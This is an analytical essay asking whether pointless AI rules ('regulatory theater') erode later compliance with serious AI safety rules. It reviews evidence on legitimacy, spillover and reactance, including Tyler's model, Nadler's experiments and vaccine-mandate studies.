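# Does Regulatory Theater Weaken Later Compliance with Serious AI Safety Rules?

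## What regulatory theater is and how it might weaken later rules

Critics call a rule regulatory theater when it produces visible activity but does little or nothing about the risk it is meant to reduce. The phrase comes from "security theater", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that make people feel secure without making them so. Popik's *Security Theater* traces the term and gives the standard example of airline passengers taking off their shoes. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that overly prescriptive laws could impose tests that waste a lot of time without improving safety, which he called "safety theater".

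The usual complaint about such rules is that they waste money. A more worrying complaint is that people who have had to obey pointless rules take the next rule less seriously, even when it matters. This idea appears in *Of the Manner of Composing Laws*, a book of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), which says that "useless laws debilitate such as are necessary". Montesquieu adds that laws people can easily dodge also weaken legislation. For example, Roman law guaranteed an heir a quarter of the inheritance, but a second law let the person making the will cancel that guarantee. This shows how a law can become ineffective, but Montesquieu gives no example of a necessary law being weakened as a result.

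Regulatory theater can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) reprints a passage in which Schneier remarks that frightened people want something done and their leaders oblige. According to the economics site ProMarket, regulators can win public credit for protecting people without protecting them, and under some conditions a regulator and a friendly industry both gain by quarrelling in public. The closest thing to a scholarly account is *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia*, by the legal scholar Albert Lin. It describes "too-easy solutions" in environmental law, which are cheap policies that appear to solve a problem but leave its root cause alone. Some are fig leaves, which let a government appear to act, and others are pipe dreams, which are flawed from the start though their sponsors sincerely expect them to work. A sound rule can also become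 ineffective if it relies on a measurable stand-in for the danger and the technology changes so that the stand-in no longer tracks that danger. LawAI, a research institute, calls this the "governance misspecification problem".

### What theater is not

A rule is theater if full compliance by everyone would leave the risk about the same, counting indirect as well as direct effects.

Expensive rules often aren't theater. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models. No law requires companies to keep them. If one did, companies could reasonably complain about the cost, but the rule wouldn't be theater as long as the classifiers stopped dangerous answers.

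An unjust rule can also serve its purpose. Montesquieu mentions an Athenian decree that the city's "useless people" be put to death during a siege. The decree was monstrous, but it presumably saved food. People may defy an unfair rule because it is unfair, so evidence that they do so doesn't by itself show how they respond to pointless rules.

Weak rules that yield information are harder to classify. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires facilities to report how much of various toxic chemicals they release each year, but it sets no limit on those releases. Lin nonetheless credits it with pushing facilities to cut their pollution by making their releases public, and he considers it a partial solution. The AI researcher and blogger Michael Dickens makes a similar case for light AI rules in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). He argues that published safety tests and whistleblower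 protections make alarming behavior by AI systems more likely to come to light. He is less sure about compulsory safety plans, since a company that must follow its plan has a reason to write an undemanding one.

Finally, a good rule that nobody enforces can be hard to tell from theater. A ban on dumping solvent into a river does nothing in a county with no inspector. But the river would be clean if everyone obeyed the ban, so the county can fix the problem by hiring an inspector. Inspectors can't fix a rule that is theater, because even full compliance with it would not solve the problem.

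### Being theater and seeming to be theater

The test above concerns what a rule does. Perceived pointlessness is the belief, among the people subject to a rule, that following it achieves nothing, whether or not they are right. Only this belief can change their attitudes, so a useful rule that everybody despises might make people cynical, but a useless rule that everybody trusts will not.

Schneier's idea of security theater concerns what the audience believes, whereas the argument about later compliance concerns what the performers believe. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) uses the example of the radio tags that hospitals put on newborns' ankles. Abduction is very rare, about 1 baby in 375,000, and the tags mainly calm the parents, which Schneier thinks can be worth the money. The performers here are the staff who must fit the tags and answer the alarms, and they can think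 the procedure is silly even when it reassures the parents.

Believing that a rule is theater can also help make it so. Samaha (2012), in *Regulation for the Sake of Appearance*, notes that appearance is sometimes disconnected from reality and sometimes helps shape it over time. If engineers think a rule is useless, they may comply so half-heartedly that it becomes useless. Whether a rule is in fact theater is often hard to establish. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that there is no agreed definition of adequate AI regulation and no standard measure of whether a law makes models safer. Calling an AI law theater is therefore usually evidence only of what the speaker believes.

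Three cases show how the two can come apart.

- *A consent banner that nobody reads.* A website asks visitors to agree to tracking, and they click whatever makes the box go away. As a means of informed choice this is theater, and most people who click it, or build it, could tell you so. The law behind the banner may still restrain what the company does with the data. A visitor who sees only the banner may write off the whole law.
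- *An airport check that catches nothing.* Zero catches is what a useless check would produce, and also what a perfect deterrent would produce. Schneier recalls the National Guard troops in American airports after September 11, 2001, who had no bullets in their guns. He saw no security value in them, though he thought they were probably right for calming the public. An attacker who did not know about the bullets might have stayed home. Passengers never see the attack that did not happen, so a check like this can work and still strike nearly everyone as pointless. To find out, one would have to compare airports with and without it.
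- *A safety report that engineers think useless and regulators use.* The engineers write it, nothing about their model changes, and they conclude that they have wasted a month. Meanwhile an official reads reports from several companies side by side, notices that one of them never tests for a serious danger, and drafts a better rule. This is not theater, but it is perceived theater.

If belief causes the damage, the report could harm later compliance as much as the banner. A legislature can drop the banner without losing anything, but dropping the report would deprive the regulator of information. It would be better to keep the report and tell the engineers what became of their work.

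### Compliance, and the reasons for it

Formal compliance means doing what the text of a rule requires, such as filing a document. Substantive compliance means serving the rule's purpose. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post, predicts that companies will present a new and more dangerous model as a slight improvement on the old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. Their paperwork would be in order, but they would be defeating the purpose of certification. Contempt for a rule is likely to weaken substantive compliance first, because a careless test is harder to spot than a missing document.

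People comply with rules for several reasons besides fear of a penalty. One is legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that one ought to obey it. Another is intrinsic motivation, doing something because one thinks it right or rewarding in itself. An engineer may run a careful safety test because she believes the agency is entitled to ask for it, or because she does not want to release something dangerous. Spillover is a change in compliance with one rule caused by experience with a different rule, and where it occurs would depend on which motive is weakened. If a pointless rule undermines the agency's legitimacy, compliance with that agency's other rules should fall, whatever their subject. Safety work in general should suffer if the rule weakens the engineer's own wish to do it, including work that no law requires.

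That second possibility is why voluntary promises belong in the discussion along with law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A frontier safety obligation is a legal duty on developers of the most capable models that is meant to prevent severe harm. The state laws passed so far in California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure of safety procedures, test results and serious incidents; the European Union's regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Heavier duties are under discussion. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models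 for four specific dangers and that the government be able to block a release. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about safety that no law requires it to make. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company can rewrite that policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

### The argument, premise by premise

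For an early, pointless AI rule to weaken compliance with a later, serious one, five things have to be true.

1. **People obey a rule less if they think it lacks point or authority.** A survey in which rule-breakers call the rule silly is weak support, because people who break a rule have a motive to think so afterwards. Better evidence would come from changing the belief and leaving the penalty alone, for instance by explaining to half the staff what the rule achieves. If the two halves then comply equally well, people grumble and obey, and the argument stops here.

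2. **That attitude spreads to other rules.** The evidence to look for is lower compliance with rule B among people who have just dealt with a pointless rule A, compared with people who have not. Contempt might instead stay where it started. It is even possible that a sensible rule looks better beside a foolish one.

3. **It lasts until the serious rule arrives.** Years may pass between the two, and staff leave. An experiment that measures attitudes ten minutes later cannot settle this; one would have to follow the same people or firms for years. The premise fails if the resentment fades, or if a bad accident in the meantime persuades everyone that the new rule is needed.

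4. **It operates in companies as well as in individuals.** A company has lawyers, budgets and procedures, and its compliance department may file a flawless report that every engineer in the building despises. Support would be a link between what managers and staff think of a regulator and what their firm does, among firms that face similar costs and inspections. If cost and inspection account for all the differences, attitudes are beside the point.

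5. **It is not outweighed by penalties, or by skills and staff gained from the early rule.** Even a silly rule may lead a firm to hire people who know how to answer a regulator. Dickens notes that early measures can also settle who will oversee safety when stricter law comes. This premise holds only if firms with the pointless rule behind them do worse on the serious one all told, with the penalties in force and the new staff at their desks. If they do better, the early rule was a help, whatever anyone thought of it.

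The first four premises behave like factors in a product. Let *L* be the willingness to comply that people lose over the early rule, *s* the share of that loss that spreads to the later rule, *t* the share that survives the wait, and *c* the share that shows up in what the company does. With *G* for whatever penalties and inherited skills make good, the net harm is

*L* × *s* × *t* × *c* − *G*.

For illustration, if *s*, *t* and *c* are each one half, an eighth of the original loss remains to weigh against *G*. The effect can therefore be small even when each premise is fairly plausible, and if any one factor is near zero, the effect is too, almost regardless of the others. This makes the argument weaker than it sounds in a single sentence like Montesquieu's.

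Other harms are also easy to mistake for this one. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post made up of short fictions, a safety engineer named Alice is alarmed by what a new model may be able to do. Her manager orders her to drop that and fix a minor fault in face recognition, because an outdated rule covers it and the company cannot launch otherwise. Alice cares about safety as much as before, but the rule leaves her less time to work on it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same problem inside his company, where a rigid list of requirements could easily lead to minor items taking up 95% of the compliance effort. His figure is a guess, and Anthropic has a stake in how lawmakers write the rules. But Anthropic wrote these requirements for itself, so resentment of an outside authority cannot explain the problem.

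Theater might also weaken later rules in two political ways. It may persuade the public that the problem is under control, so that no serious rule follows. Dickens calls a version of this "regulation fatigue" and finds the evidence unclear on whether small rules lead to bigger ones or prevent them. Theater may instead provoke a backlash, as Amodei predicts. Both would affect whether a serious law passes, but they don't explain how well companies would obey it afterward.

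### An ideal test

A regulator free to run any experiment could largely answer whether regulatory theater weakens later compliance. It would randomly assign several hundred comparable firms to three groups. The first would get a rule that reduces no risk, the second a useful rule that costs just as much to follow, and the third no rule. Two years later, all the firms would get the same important rule, with the same penalties. Inspectors who don't know which group each firm was in would then make unannounced visits to check both the firms' practices and their filings.

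Comparing the first group with the third would show the early rule's net effect, including both resentment and useful new staff. Comparing the first with the second would separate the effect of pointlessness from that of expense. The second group might also have learned more that was useful, so the experimenters would want the two early rules to require similar skills. Interviews before the important rule was introduced would show whether the first group had thought its early rule pointless and whether it still did. If half the firms in each group got the important rule from a new agency, the results would also show whether firms felt contempt for the original agency or for rules in general.

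Nobody is likely to run this experiment. A government could hardly defend imposing a rule it knew to be useless, and statutes normally bind every firm in a class at once. Very few companies build the most capable AI models, so if they were divided into three groups, one change of chief executive could affect the result more than the rules did. The alternatives are laboratory experiments, which can assign rules randomly but seldom last more than an hour or so, and records of real firms, which cover years but lack random assignment.

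## Do people obey laws because they think them legitimate?

The first premise is that people are less likely to obey a rule if they think it is pointless or lacks authority. Most of the research concerns authority, and much of it tests the ideas of Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School. In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler argued that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate are less likely to break the law, because they think they ought to obey even if no one would punish them for disobeying.

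### Tyler's model

Tyler's explanation starts with procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from what it decides. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023), people want officials to decide neutrally, apply the rules consistently, hear their side and treat them with respect. A driver who gets a speeding ticket may think the officer fair because she listened and explained why she had stopped him, even though he still has to pay.

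Fair treatment raises legitimacy. Researchers who study policing usually measure legitimacy by asking whether people feel a moral duty to follow an officer's instructions even when they disagree with them, and whether they think the police share their values. These researchers disagree about why fair treatment has this effect. One explanation is that respect from an authority makes people feel they belong to the group it represents, which makes them more willing to support it. Chan and colleagues pooled 123 studies covering about 200,000 people, and their results fit that explanation. Experiments in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality* (Pósch, 2018) suggested instead that fair treatment works through people's sense of their own power.

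Legitimacy raises compliance without the threat of punishment. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) argue in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* that this is its advantage over deterrence, which needs constant and expensive surveillance. They accept that punishment works when people think it likely, but argue that authorities can seldom make it likely enough.

### How strong the links are

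*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies, which supplied 95 samples and 196 effect sizes. The effect sizes were correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Twelve samples were longitudinal, meaning that researchers followed the same people over time.

| Link | All studies | Longitudinal studies only |
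|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | .47 | .37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | .14 | .23 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | .10 | .06 |

A correction for studies that may have gone unpublished lowers the .23 to .19. Walters and Bolger also estimated the links together to separate the effect of fairness on compliance from that of legitimacy. In the longitudinal data, fairness still predicted legitimacy (.32) and legitimacy still predicted compliance (.22), but fairness had no detectable separate effect on compliance. Fairness therefore seems to affect compliance, if at all, through legitimacy. If both links are causal, raising someone's view of an authority's fairness by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) would raise compliance by only about 7% of a standard deviation (.32 × .22).

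The .14 in the middle row matters most for the first premise. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in compliance that goes with legitimacy, about 2%. Suppose people are split at the median into those who think the law more legitimate and those who think it less so, and split again into better and worse compliers. If the two splits correlate at .14, about 57% of those who think the law more legitimate are among the better compliers, against 43% of the rest. With the longitudinal figure, it would be about 61% against 39%. A regulator would notice a gap of that size across thousands of people, but couldn't use it to predict reliably what any one of them will do.

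The correlations behind the .14 average also vary a lot. Of the 55 samples, 27 come from the 2010 European Social Survey, one for each country. That survey measured compliance by asking how often people had bought stolen goods or made false insurance claims in the past five years. Its correlations ranged from −.01 in Ukraine to .17 in Ireland and Spain. Two questions can measure a person's obedience only roughly, which pulls correlations toward zero, so the true link may be stronger than .14. The sample closest to business regulation consists of 359 Australians who had broken tax law. Their sense of a duty to obey the tax office correlated at .22 with their compliance four years later.

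### Whether legitimacy is a cause

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, repeat their 2017 objection that researchers have treated these correlations as causal. People who break the law may come to think badly of the police to excuse themselves, which would produce the same correlation. Or a third factor, such as family or neighborhood, may shape both attitudes and conduct. *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, a critique of the reform movement that grew out of Tyler's work, also accepts that fairness and legitimacy are correlated but finds little evidence that efforts to police fairly make the public much more cooperative.

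More fundamentally, Nagin and Telep argue that people's views of the police build up over a lifetime from history, culture, community and family, so a few encounters with officers will hardly change them. This is also a problem for the argument about regulatory theater, because one silly rule might likewise do little to change people's views of a regulator. Early rules might matter more for a new agency, which has no such history, but studies of long-established police forces can't show that. Nagin and Telep are most doubtful that views of the police affect violent and property crime, because the laws against it have an enduring legitimacy of their own. A duty to file a technical report has no comparable moral backing, so compliance with it may depend more on what people think of the agency.

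Several researchers have since tried to settle the question of cause. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, looked for reverse causation among almost 400 young people in New Hampshire, many of whom had been answering surveys about the police and their own delinquency for nearly three years. Each read a story in which a boy named Edward asks the police for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but the versions differ in whether he hears Edward out or cuts him off, and in whether the police enforce the rule on everyone or a friend with connections has already got a permit. Listening and even-handedness both raised readers' ratings of the officer's fairness and legitimacy, but the experiment did not test compliance. Readers' earlier opinions of the police did not affect how fair they thought the officer was, which counts against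 one form of reverse causation, though more delinquent readers did sometimes judge him less fair. Opinions of the police from almost three years before still predicted how legitimate readers thought the officer was, which supports Nagin and Telep's point about accumulation.

The link from legitimacy to compliance is harder to test, because experimenters can control how an officer behaves but not what people believe. Pósch studied it using data from a Scottish trial of fair policing and a set of online experiments. He used causal mediation analysis, statistical methods that divide an effect into the parts that pass through different beliefs, and found that a sense of duty to obey affected compliance. These methods are valid only if no unmeasured factor shapes both the belief and the behavior, and the critics doubt that this condition holds.

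An earlier review, *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), pooled evaluations of programs in which police officers talked to the public fairly and respectfully. Compliance improved, but perceived legitimacy did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Courtesy may therefore improve compliance through something other than legitimacy, perhaps because people respond to courtesy with cooperation.

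The newest experiments are less favorable to Tyler. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) describes a preregistered study, meaning one planned in writing beforehand, in which 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. Better treatment went with higher ratings of legitimacy but not with more compliance. The researchers also ran placebo tests to check whether reading about a polite officer changed assumptions it was not meant to change, since those assumptions could be producing the effect. The results weakened the causal claims. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, had examined how well 20 earlier studies dealt with this problem. When researchers repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, for *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice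 theory in the Netherlands* (2026), fair treatment again went with legitimacy and a key causal assumption again looked unsafe. Dutch respondents suggested they would comply because society expects it, and not necessarily because of anything the officer did.

The evidence that fair treatment raises legitimacy is fairly good, at least for the encounter in question, but the evidence that legitimacy then raises compliance is much weaker. The first premise depends on this link between legitimacy and compliance. There is also some evidence that an authority can recover from a bad reputation. In *General Views and Encounter-Specific Information* (2026), another experiment with written encounters, fair treatment made the most difference to people who started with a low opinion of the police.

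### Useless rules and distrusted rule-makers

Nearly all of this research asks people about an authority rather than a rule. Walters and Bolger included only studies that asked about the fairness and legitimacy of bodies such as the police, courts, prisons and tax offices. But an engineer can accept an agency's right to demand a report and still consider the report a waste of time, or think the agency has no business regulating her and still agree that the test it wants is a good one.

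Researchers usually measure legitimacy by asking people whether they feel bound by instructions they disagree with, so anyone who scores high has more or less said that they would follow a rule they thought useless. Hoeft et al. (2025) draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz for a similar idea. Without a law, people may weigh all the reasons for and against an act, but when the stakes are low, a legal norm simplifies the decision. Someone who treats the law that way may never ask what a minor rule is for.

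Pointless rules could still reduce compliance by making people think less of whoever issues them. Walters and Bolger mention that the performance of the police and courts also affects their legitimacy, and an agency known for useless rules would presumably lose legitimacy in the same way. Such an agency may also have failed to consult anyone or explain itself, which Tyler would count as unfair procedure. It would be hard to tell from a survey of resentful firms whether the useless rules or the unfair procedure caused their resentment.

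One survey in the pool comes closer to measuring opinions of rules. Hertogh (2015) questioned 1,182 Dutch traffic offenders and combined their support for the police and their ratings of the traffic laws into one score. That score correlated .37 with their intention to obey, well above the average of .14. However, people gave their opinions and their intentions in the same survey, which tends to raise the correlation, and we can't tell from the combined score whether the laws or the police mattered more.

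In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested the effect of a rule's purpose as part of a series of online experiments with 14,034 people. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. They began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The experimenters told them that the rule was to wait for the green light. Waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned, they acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Between 55% and 70% waited anyway. Evidently, a rule can have no visible purpose and most people will still obey it, even when doing so costs them money.

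In the last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues gave the same rule a purpose by having the Red Cross lose a one-dollar donation if a participant jumped the light. Compliance rose from 55% to 61% (6.8 percentage points before rounding). Adding a 10% chance that violators would lose all their money made almost no further difference, but a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%. This fits Tyler's view that punishment works where it is likely. The effect of the purpose is equivalent to a correlation of about .07, half the correlation between legitimacy and compliance. This estimate is imprecise, since the 55% alone has a margin of error of about four points either way.

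The 7 points may overstate or understate how much compliance falls when a rule seems pointless. They may overstate it because some participants may have waited out of generosity to the Red Cross, whether or not the rule seemed sensible. They may understate it because a one-dollar donation gives a rule little purpose, and because nobody told the first group that their rule was useless, so they may have assumed the researchers had a reason for it. A bigger problem is that participants can only wait at a light or not, so the game measures only formal compliance and would miss any contempt that shows up as careless work.

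Other people's opinions of a rule had a larger effect than its purpose. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do at various levels of disapproval. When no more than a fifth of others disapproved of jumping the light, 40% complied, and when more than four fifths disapproved, 60% complied. A team that openly scorns a rule may therefore reduce compliance more than an engineer who privately thinks it pointless.

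These results allow a rough guess at *L*, the willingness to comply that people lose because of the early rule. It might be 7 percentage points where contempt stays private and up to 20 where everyone comes to share it. If an eighth of that loss carries over to a later rule, as in the earlier illustration, compliance with the later rule would fall by about 1 to 2.5 points, before counting *G*. A game that lasts a few seconds is weak evidence for either estimate of *L*, and the loss could be several times larger for careless testing.

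## Does contempt for one rule spread to others?

The second premise is that people who lose respect for one rule become less willing to obey others. Montesquieu assumed this when he wrote about useless laws. So did the American leaders who worried toward the end of Prohibition that widespread violation of the alcohol ban had weakened respect for law in general.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley developed the fullest version of the idea in the 1990s, and *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) restates it. They argue that most people obey the law because they want to do right and keep the good opinion of others, and only partly because they fear punishment. When such people can't easily see the harm in an act, they can take a criminal ban as a sign that the act is wrong. But they will do so only while the law has moral credibility,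 which it earns by punishing what the community thinks deserves punishment and sparing the rest. Each law that departs from shared views of justice makes the whole body of law a less reliable guide. Robinson and colleagues expect the damage mostly in borderline cases, because people already know that acts such as murder are wrong.

Robinson and Darley were writing about unjust laws, but their reasoning might also apply to pointless ones. An engineer who trusts a regulator may take an unexplained testing requirement as a sign that the danger is real. If the regulator's last three requirements achieved nothing, she has less reason to believe that the fourth addresses a real danger. Many frontier safety obligations would be borderline cases, because the people who carry them out can't always see what harm they prevent.

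### Nadler's experiments

In *Flouting the Law* (2005), Janice Nadler used the name Flouting Thesis for the idea that people who think one law or verdict unjust become less willing to obey unrelated laws. She searched for experiments on the idea, found none, and then ran three of her own.

In the first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, supposedly for a study of journalism. Three of the stories had nothing to do with law. The other three were about laws that let the government seize property, a bill on middle-class income tax, and a bill that would let landlords search apartments without a warrant. Half the students, chosen at random, read versions that stressed the benefits of these measures, and the other half read versions that stressed the harm. Then, in what looked like a separate study, a different experimenter asked the students to rate from 0% to 100% how likely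 they were to do each of eight illegal things, such as parking in a no-parking zone or copying software.

Students who had read about the unjust laws were more willing to break the unrelated ones, by 0.41 standard deviations (p < .05). At that size, a randomly chosen student from this group would be more willing to break the unrelated laws than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 61% of the time. With only 98 students, however, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice the measured size. Among the individual offenses, only software copying showed a statistically significant difference, though illegal parking, eating food in a shop without paying and taking office supplies came close. The two groups didn't differ at all on tax, even though one of the unjust laws was a tax law. Nadler points out that students of about 18 have probably had little experience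 filing tax returns.

The experiment's design helps the argument about regulatory theater because it compared bad laws with unremarkable ones rather than admirable ones. In a pilot test, other students rated the "just" laws at 5.05 on a nine-point scale, almost exactly neutral, and the unjust ones at 2.95. But Nadler measured only what students said they would do, and she did so within the hour. She also acknowledges that reading about bad laws may simply have put them in a bad mood.

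In the next two experiments she used mock jurors to get closer to measuring behavior, because researchers can't ethically tempt people into much real crime. In Experiment 2a, 228 students watched a television report about David Cash, who walked away after seeing his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino bathroom. The friend raped and murdered her. Half the students then read that Cash went to prison for a year, and half read that he went unpunished. All of them next judged the case of a homeless man who had taken a shopping cart to hold his belongings. He had two earlier felony convictions, so a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The evidence left no doubt that he had done it, and the judge told jurors to apply the law whatever they felt about it, so voting not guilty meant disobeying the judge.

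Overall, the verdict on Cash made no detectable difference: 43% voted not guilty after reading that he went free, and 41% after reading that he went to prison. Nadler then separated the sexes, because the crime had a female victim and male perpetrators. Among women, 46% voted not guilty after the unjust outcome and 32% after the just one, as the thesis predicts. Among men, 38% did so after the unjust outcome and 57% after the just one, which is the opposite of the prediction. The effect of the outcome differed significantly between the sexes but was not significant within either sex. Nadler had not expected this pattern and found it only after the main test showed no effect, so it needs to be tested on new participants.

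Experiment 2b did that with 149 adults recruited online (average age 37). This time 39% of those who read that Cash went free voted not guilty, compared with 16% of those who read that he went to prison, and men and women behaved alike. A third group read nothing about Cash, and 24% of them voted not guilty. Neither of the other groups differed significantly from this one, so the experiment doesn't establish whether injustice weakened obedience, which would support the argument about theater, or justice strengthened it.

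A sense of proportion may also explain the juror results more simply than contempt for law does. Someone who has just read that a man went free after leaving a child with her killer may well refuse to imprison another man for life over a shopping cart. Robinson and colleagues point out that the jurors' idea of guilt may have changed while their respect for the law stayed the same, since those who read the unjust outcome also rated the homeless man as less guilty. Nadler grants that these jurors apparently disobeyed in order to do justice and had nothing to gain. A company that skimps on a safety test saves money, so the first experiment, which involved selfish offenses, is more relevant.

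### Learning that a legal system is unjust

Robinson and colleagues extended that first experiment. They asked 207 people online to choose sentences for seven criminals and then told them the courts' actual sentences. One group saw real cases in which the sentence was far from what most people think right, usually because it was much too harsh. The other group saw cases in which the sentence was close to most people's own choice. Everyone then imagined living under the system that had produced those sentences and answered eight questions on a nine-point scale.

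People in the first group were less willing to go back and pay after accidentally driving off from a gas station (5.63 against 6.63) or to report someone who had illegally taken an arrowhead from a historical site (4.95 against 5.65). They were also less ready to conclude that a financial maneuver must be wrong because it was punished with a long prison term (4.34 against 5.16). Robinson and Darley's theory most directly predicts this last result, because it shows people relying less on the law as a guide. Responses differed significantly on six of the eight questions.

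These results probably overstate how far the effect reaches. In an earlier study of 59 people, the researchers asked twelve questions, but their discussion omitted the four on which answers did not change. They also concede that people might avoid returning to the gas station because they fear a harsh and arbitrary system rather than because they disrespect it. The participants judged an imaginary system from seven cases, all of them bad. A real regulator with one silly rule among many sensible ones would presumably lose much less credibility.

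Robinson and colleagues also describe a 2003 dissertation by Erich Greene with similar findings. After reading about cases in which the law clashed with their intuitions, Greene's participants said they were less likely to cooperate with the police or to use the law as a guide to behavior. So several experiments have found the same pattern, but nearly all of them measured only what people said they would do.

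### Pens and coin tosses

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured people's behavior. A week before the experiment, they surveyed students to find those who supported legal abortion as a matter of moral conviction. The students then read that a jury had either convicted or acquitted a doctor tried for an unlawful late-term abortion. At the end, the experimenters asked everyone to put their pens in a box. They had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who kept one.

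After a guilty verdict, 25% of the students with strong pro-choice moral views kept their pens, compared with 4% of those without strong moral views. After an acquittal, none of the pro-choice students kept theirs, compared with 15% of the others. The fairness of the trial made no significant difference, which fits poorly with Tyler's view that procedure matters most. Students' anger at the verdict also didn't predict who kept a pen.

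The percentages differ widely, but only 11 students in the whole study appear to have kept a pen. Together with the reported test statistics, the percentages imply that 3 of 12 pro-choice students kept one after a conviction, compared with 1 of 28 others. After an acquittal, none of the 28 pro-choice students did, compared with 7 of 47 others. Mullen and Nadler report p = .038 for the comparison after a conviction, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .07.

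In their second study, 106 adults wrote about one of three things: someone else's immoral act, a time they were angry because they couldn't get something done, or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result. Tails let them earn up to two dollars more in a trivia quiz. Honest reports would average 50% tails, but 76% of those who had recalled an immoral act reported tails, compared with 63% of those who had recalled being angry and 60.5% of those who had described a Tuesday.

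Only the first group differed significantly from 50%, and Mullen and Nadler concluded that remembering a moral violation makes people cheat more. But they compared each group with chance, not with the other groups. A comparison based on the group sizes shows that the gap between 76% and 60.5% could easily be luck (p of about .19). The immoral acts also didn't have to involve the law or any authority, so this study would be weak evidence about respect for rules even if the gap were real.

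### When one vaccine is compulsory and the next is not

Vaccination researchers have studied a different cause of spillover, compulsion. According to the theory that Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) explain in *Reactance revisited*, people value being able to choose, and when someone takes a choice away they feel reactance, a mixture of anger and negative thoughts that drives them to win the freedom back. A person forced to take one vaccine might protest, look for ways to avoid it, or refuse another vaccine that is still voluntary, which is spillover. Such a refusal differs from motivation crowding, in which an outside rule changes a person's own wish to do something, because the person may refuse simply to assert a freedom.

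Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, came closest to testing a compulsory rule followed by a free choice. In their online game, 297 people made two vaccination decisions, with real rewards that depended on what they did. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 of them and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made people angrier if they already had a rather negative view of vaccination. Betsch and Böhm report that, mainly because of these people, compulsion reduced uptake of the second vaccine by 39%.

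That is a large effect on an actual choice, though one made in a game. The sequence also resembles one AI companies could face, with a legal duty first and a voluntary commitment later. It is less like the main case, in which a silly law comes first, followed by a serious one that companies can't openly refuse.

Two of the same researchers tested a different setting in *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021). The study asked 993 Germans in June 2020 to imagine that a COVID-19 vaccine was either compulsory or voluntary. Some also read why high vaccination rates matter for public health or the economy. Everyone then reported their reactance and said how likely they were to get a flu shot.

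Average reactance was 3.44 on a seven-point scale under the mandate and 2.54 without it. Among opponents of mandates who read no explanation, reactance to the mandate lowered the intention to get a flu shot by an estimated 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Supporters were more annoyed when vaccination was voluntary, so the mandate reduced their reactance and thereby raised their intention by an estimated 0.29 points. Over the whole sample, the published figures imply almost no net change in intention, because reactance lowered it by about 0.18 points and the mandate's other effects raised it by about 0.20.

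Even the estimate for opponents may be too high. The researchers assigned the mandate at random, but not reactance. People who resent a mandate may have already disliked vaccines, and the model linking reactance to flu shots doesn't adjust for their earlier attitudes. This problem is worse in a follow-up with 579 Americans, who all imagined some kind of mandate, leaving no voluntary group for comparison. Each extra point of reactance went with a flu-shot intention about half a point lower, but this is only a correlation.

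*Reactance revisited* describes a larger American experiment with 1,394 people. The more a COVID-19 mandate annoyed them, the less they intended to get an unrelated chickenpox vaccine or to protect others from the coronavirus. The researchers call these effects "rather small". The link was strongest for the least regulated precautions, such as avoiding close contact, and weaker for established ones, such as wearing a mask. If companies behave similarly, resentment of an AI rule would do the most harm to safety work that nobody inspects.

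Other American experiments seem to contradict this. Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, ran four studies and found no backlash. In the last, a nationally representative sample of 606 adults imagined that their employer either required a new vaccine or preferred it but left the choice to them. Intentions to get the vaccine averaged 3.59 on a five-point scale when it was required and 3.36 when it was optional. The requirement raised intentions as much among people who were generally prone to reactance as among others.

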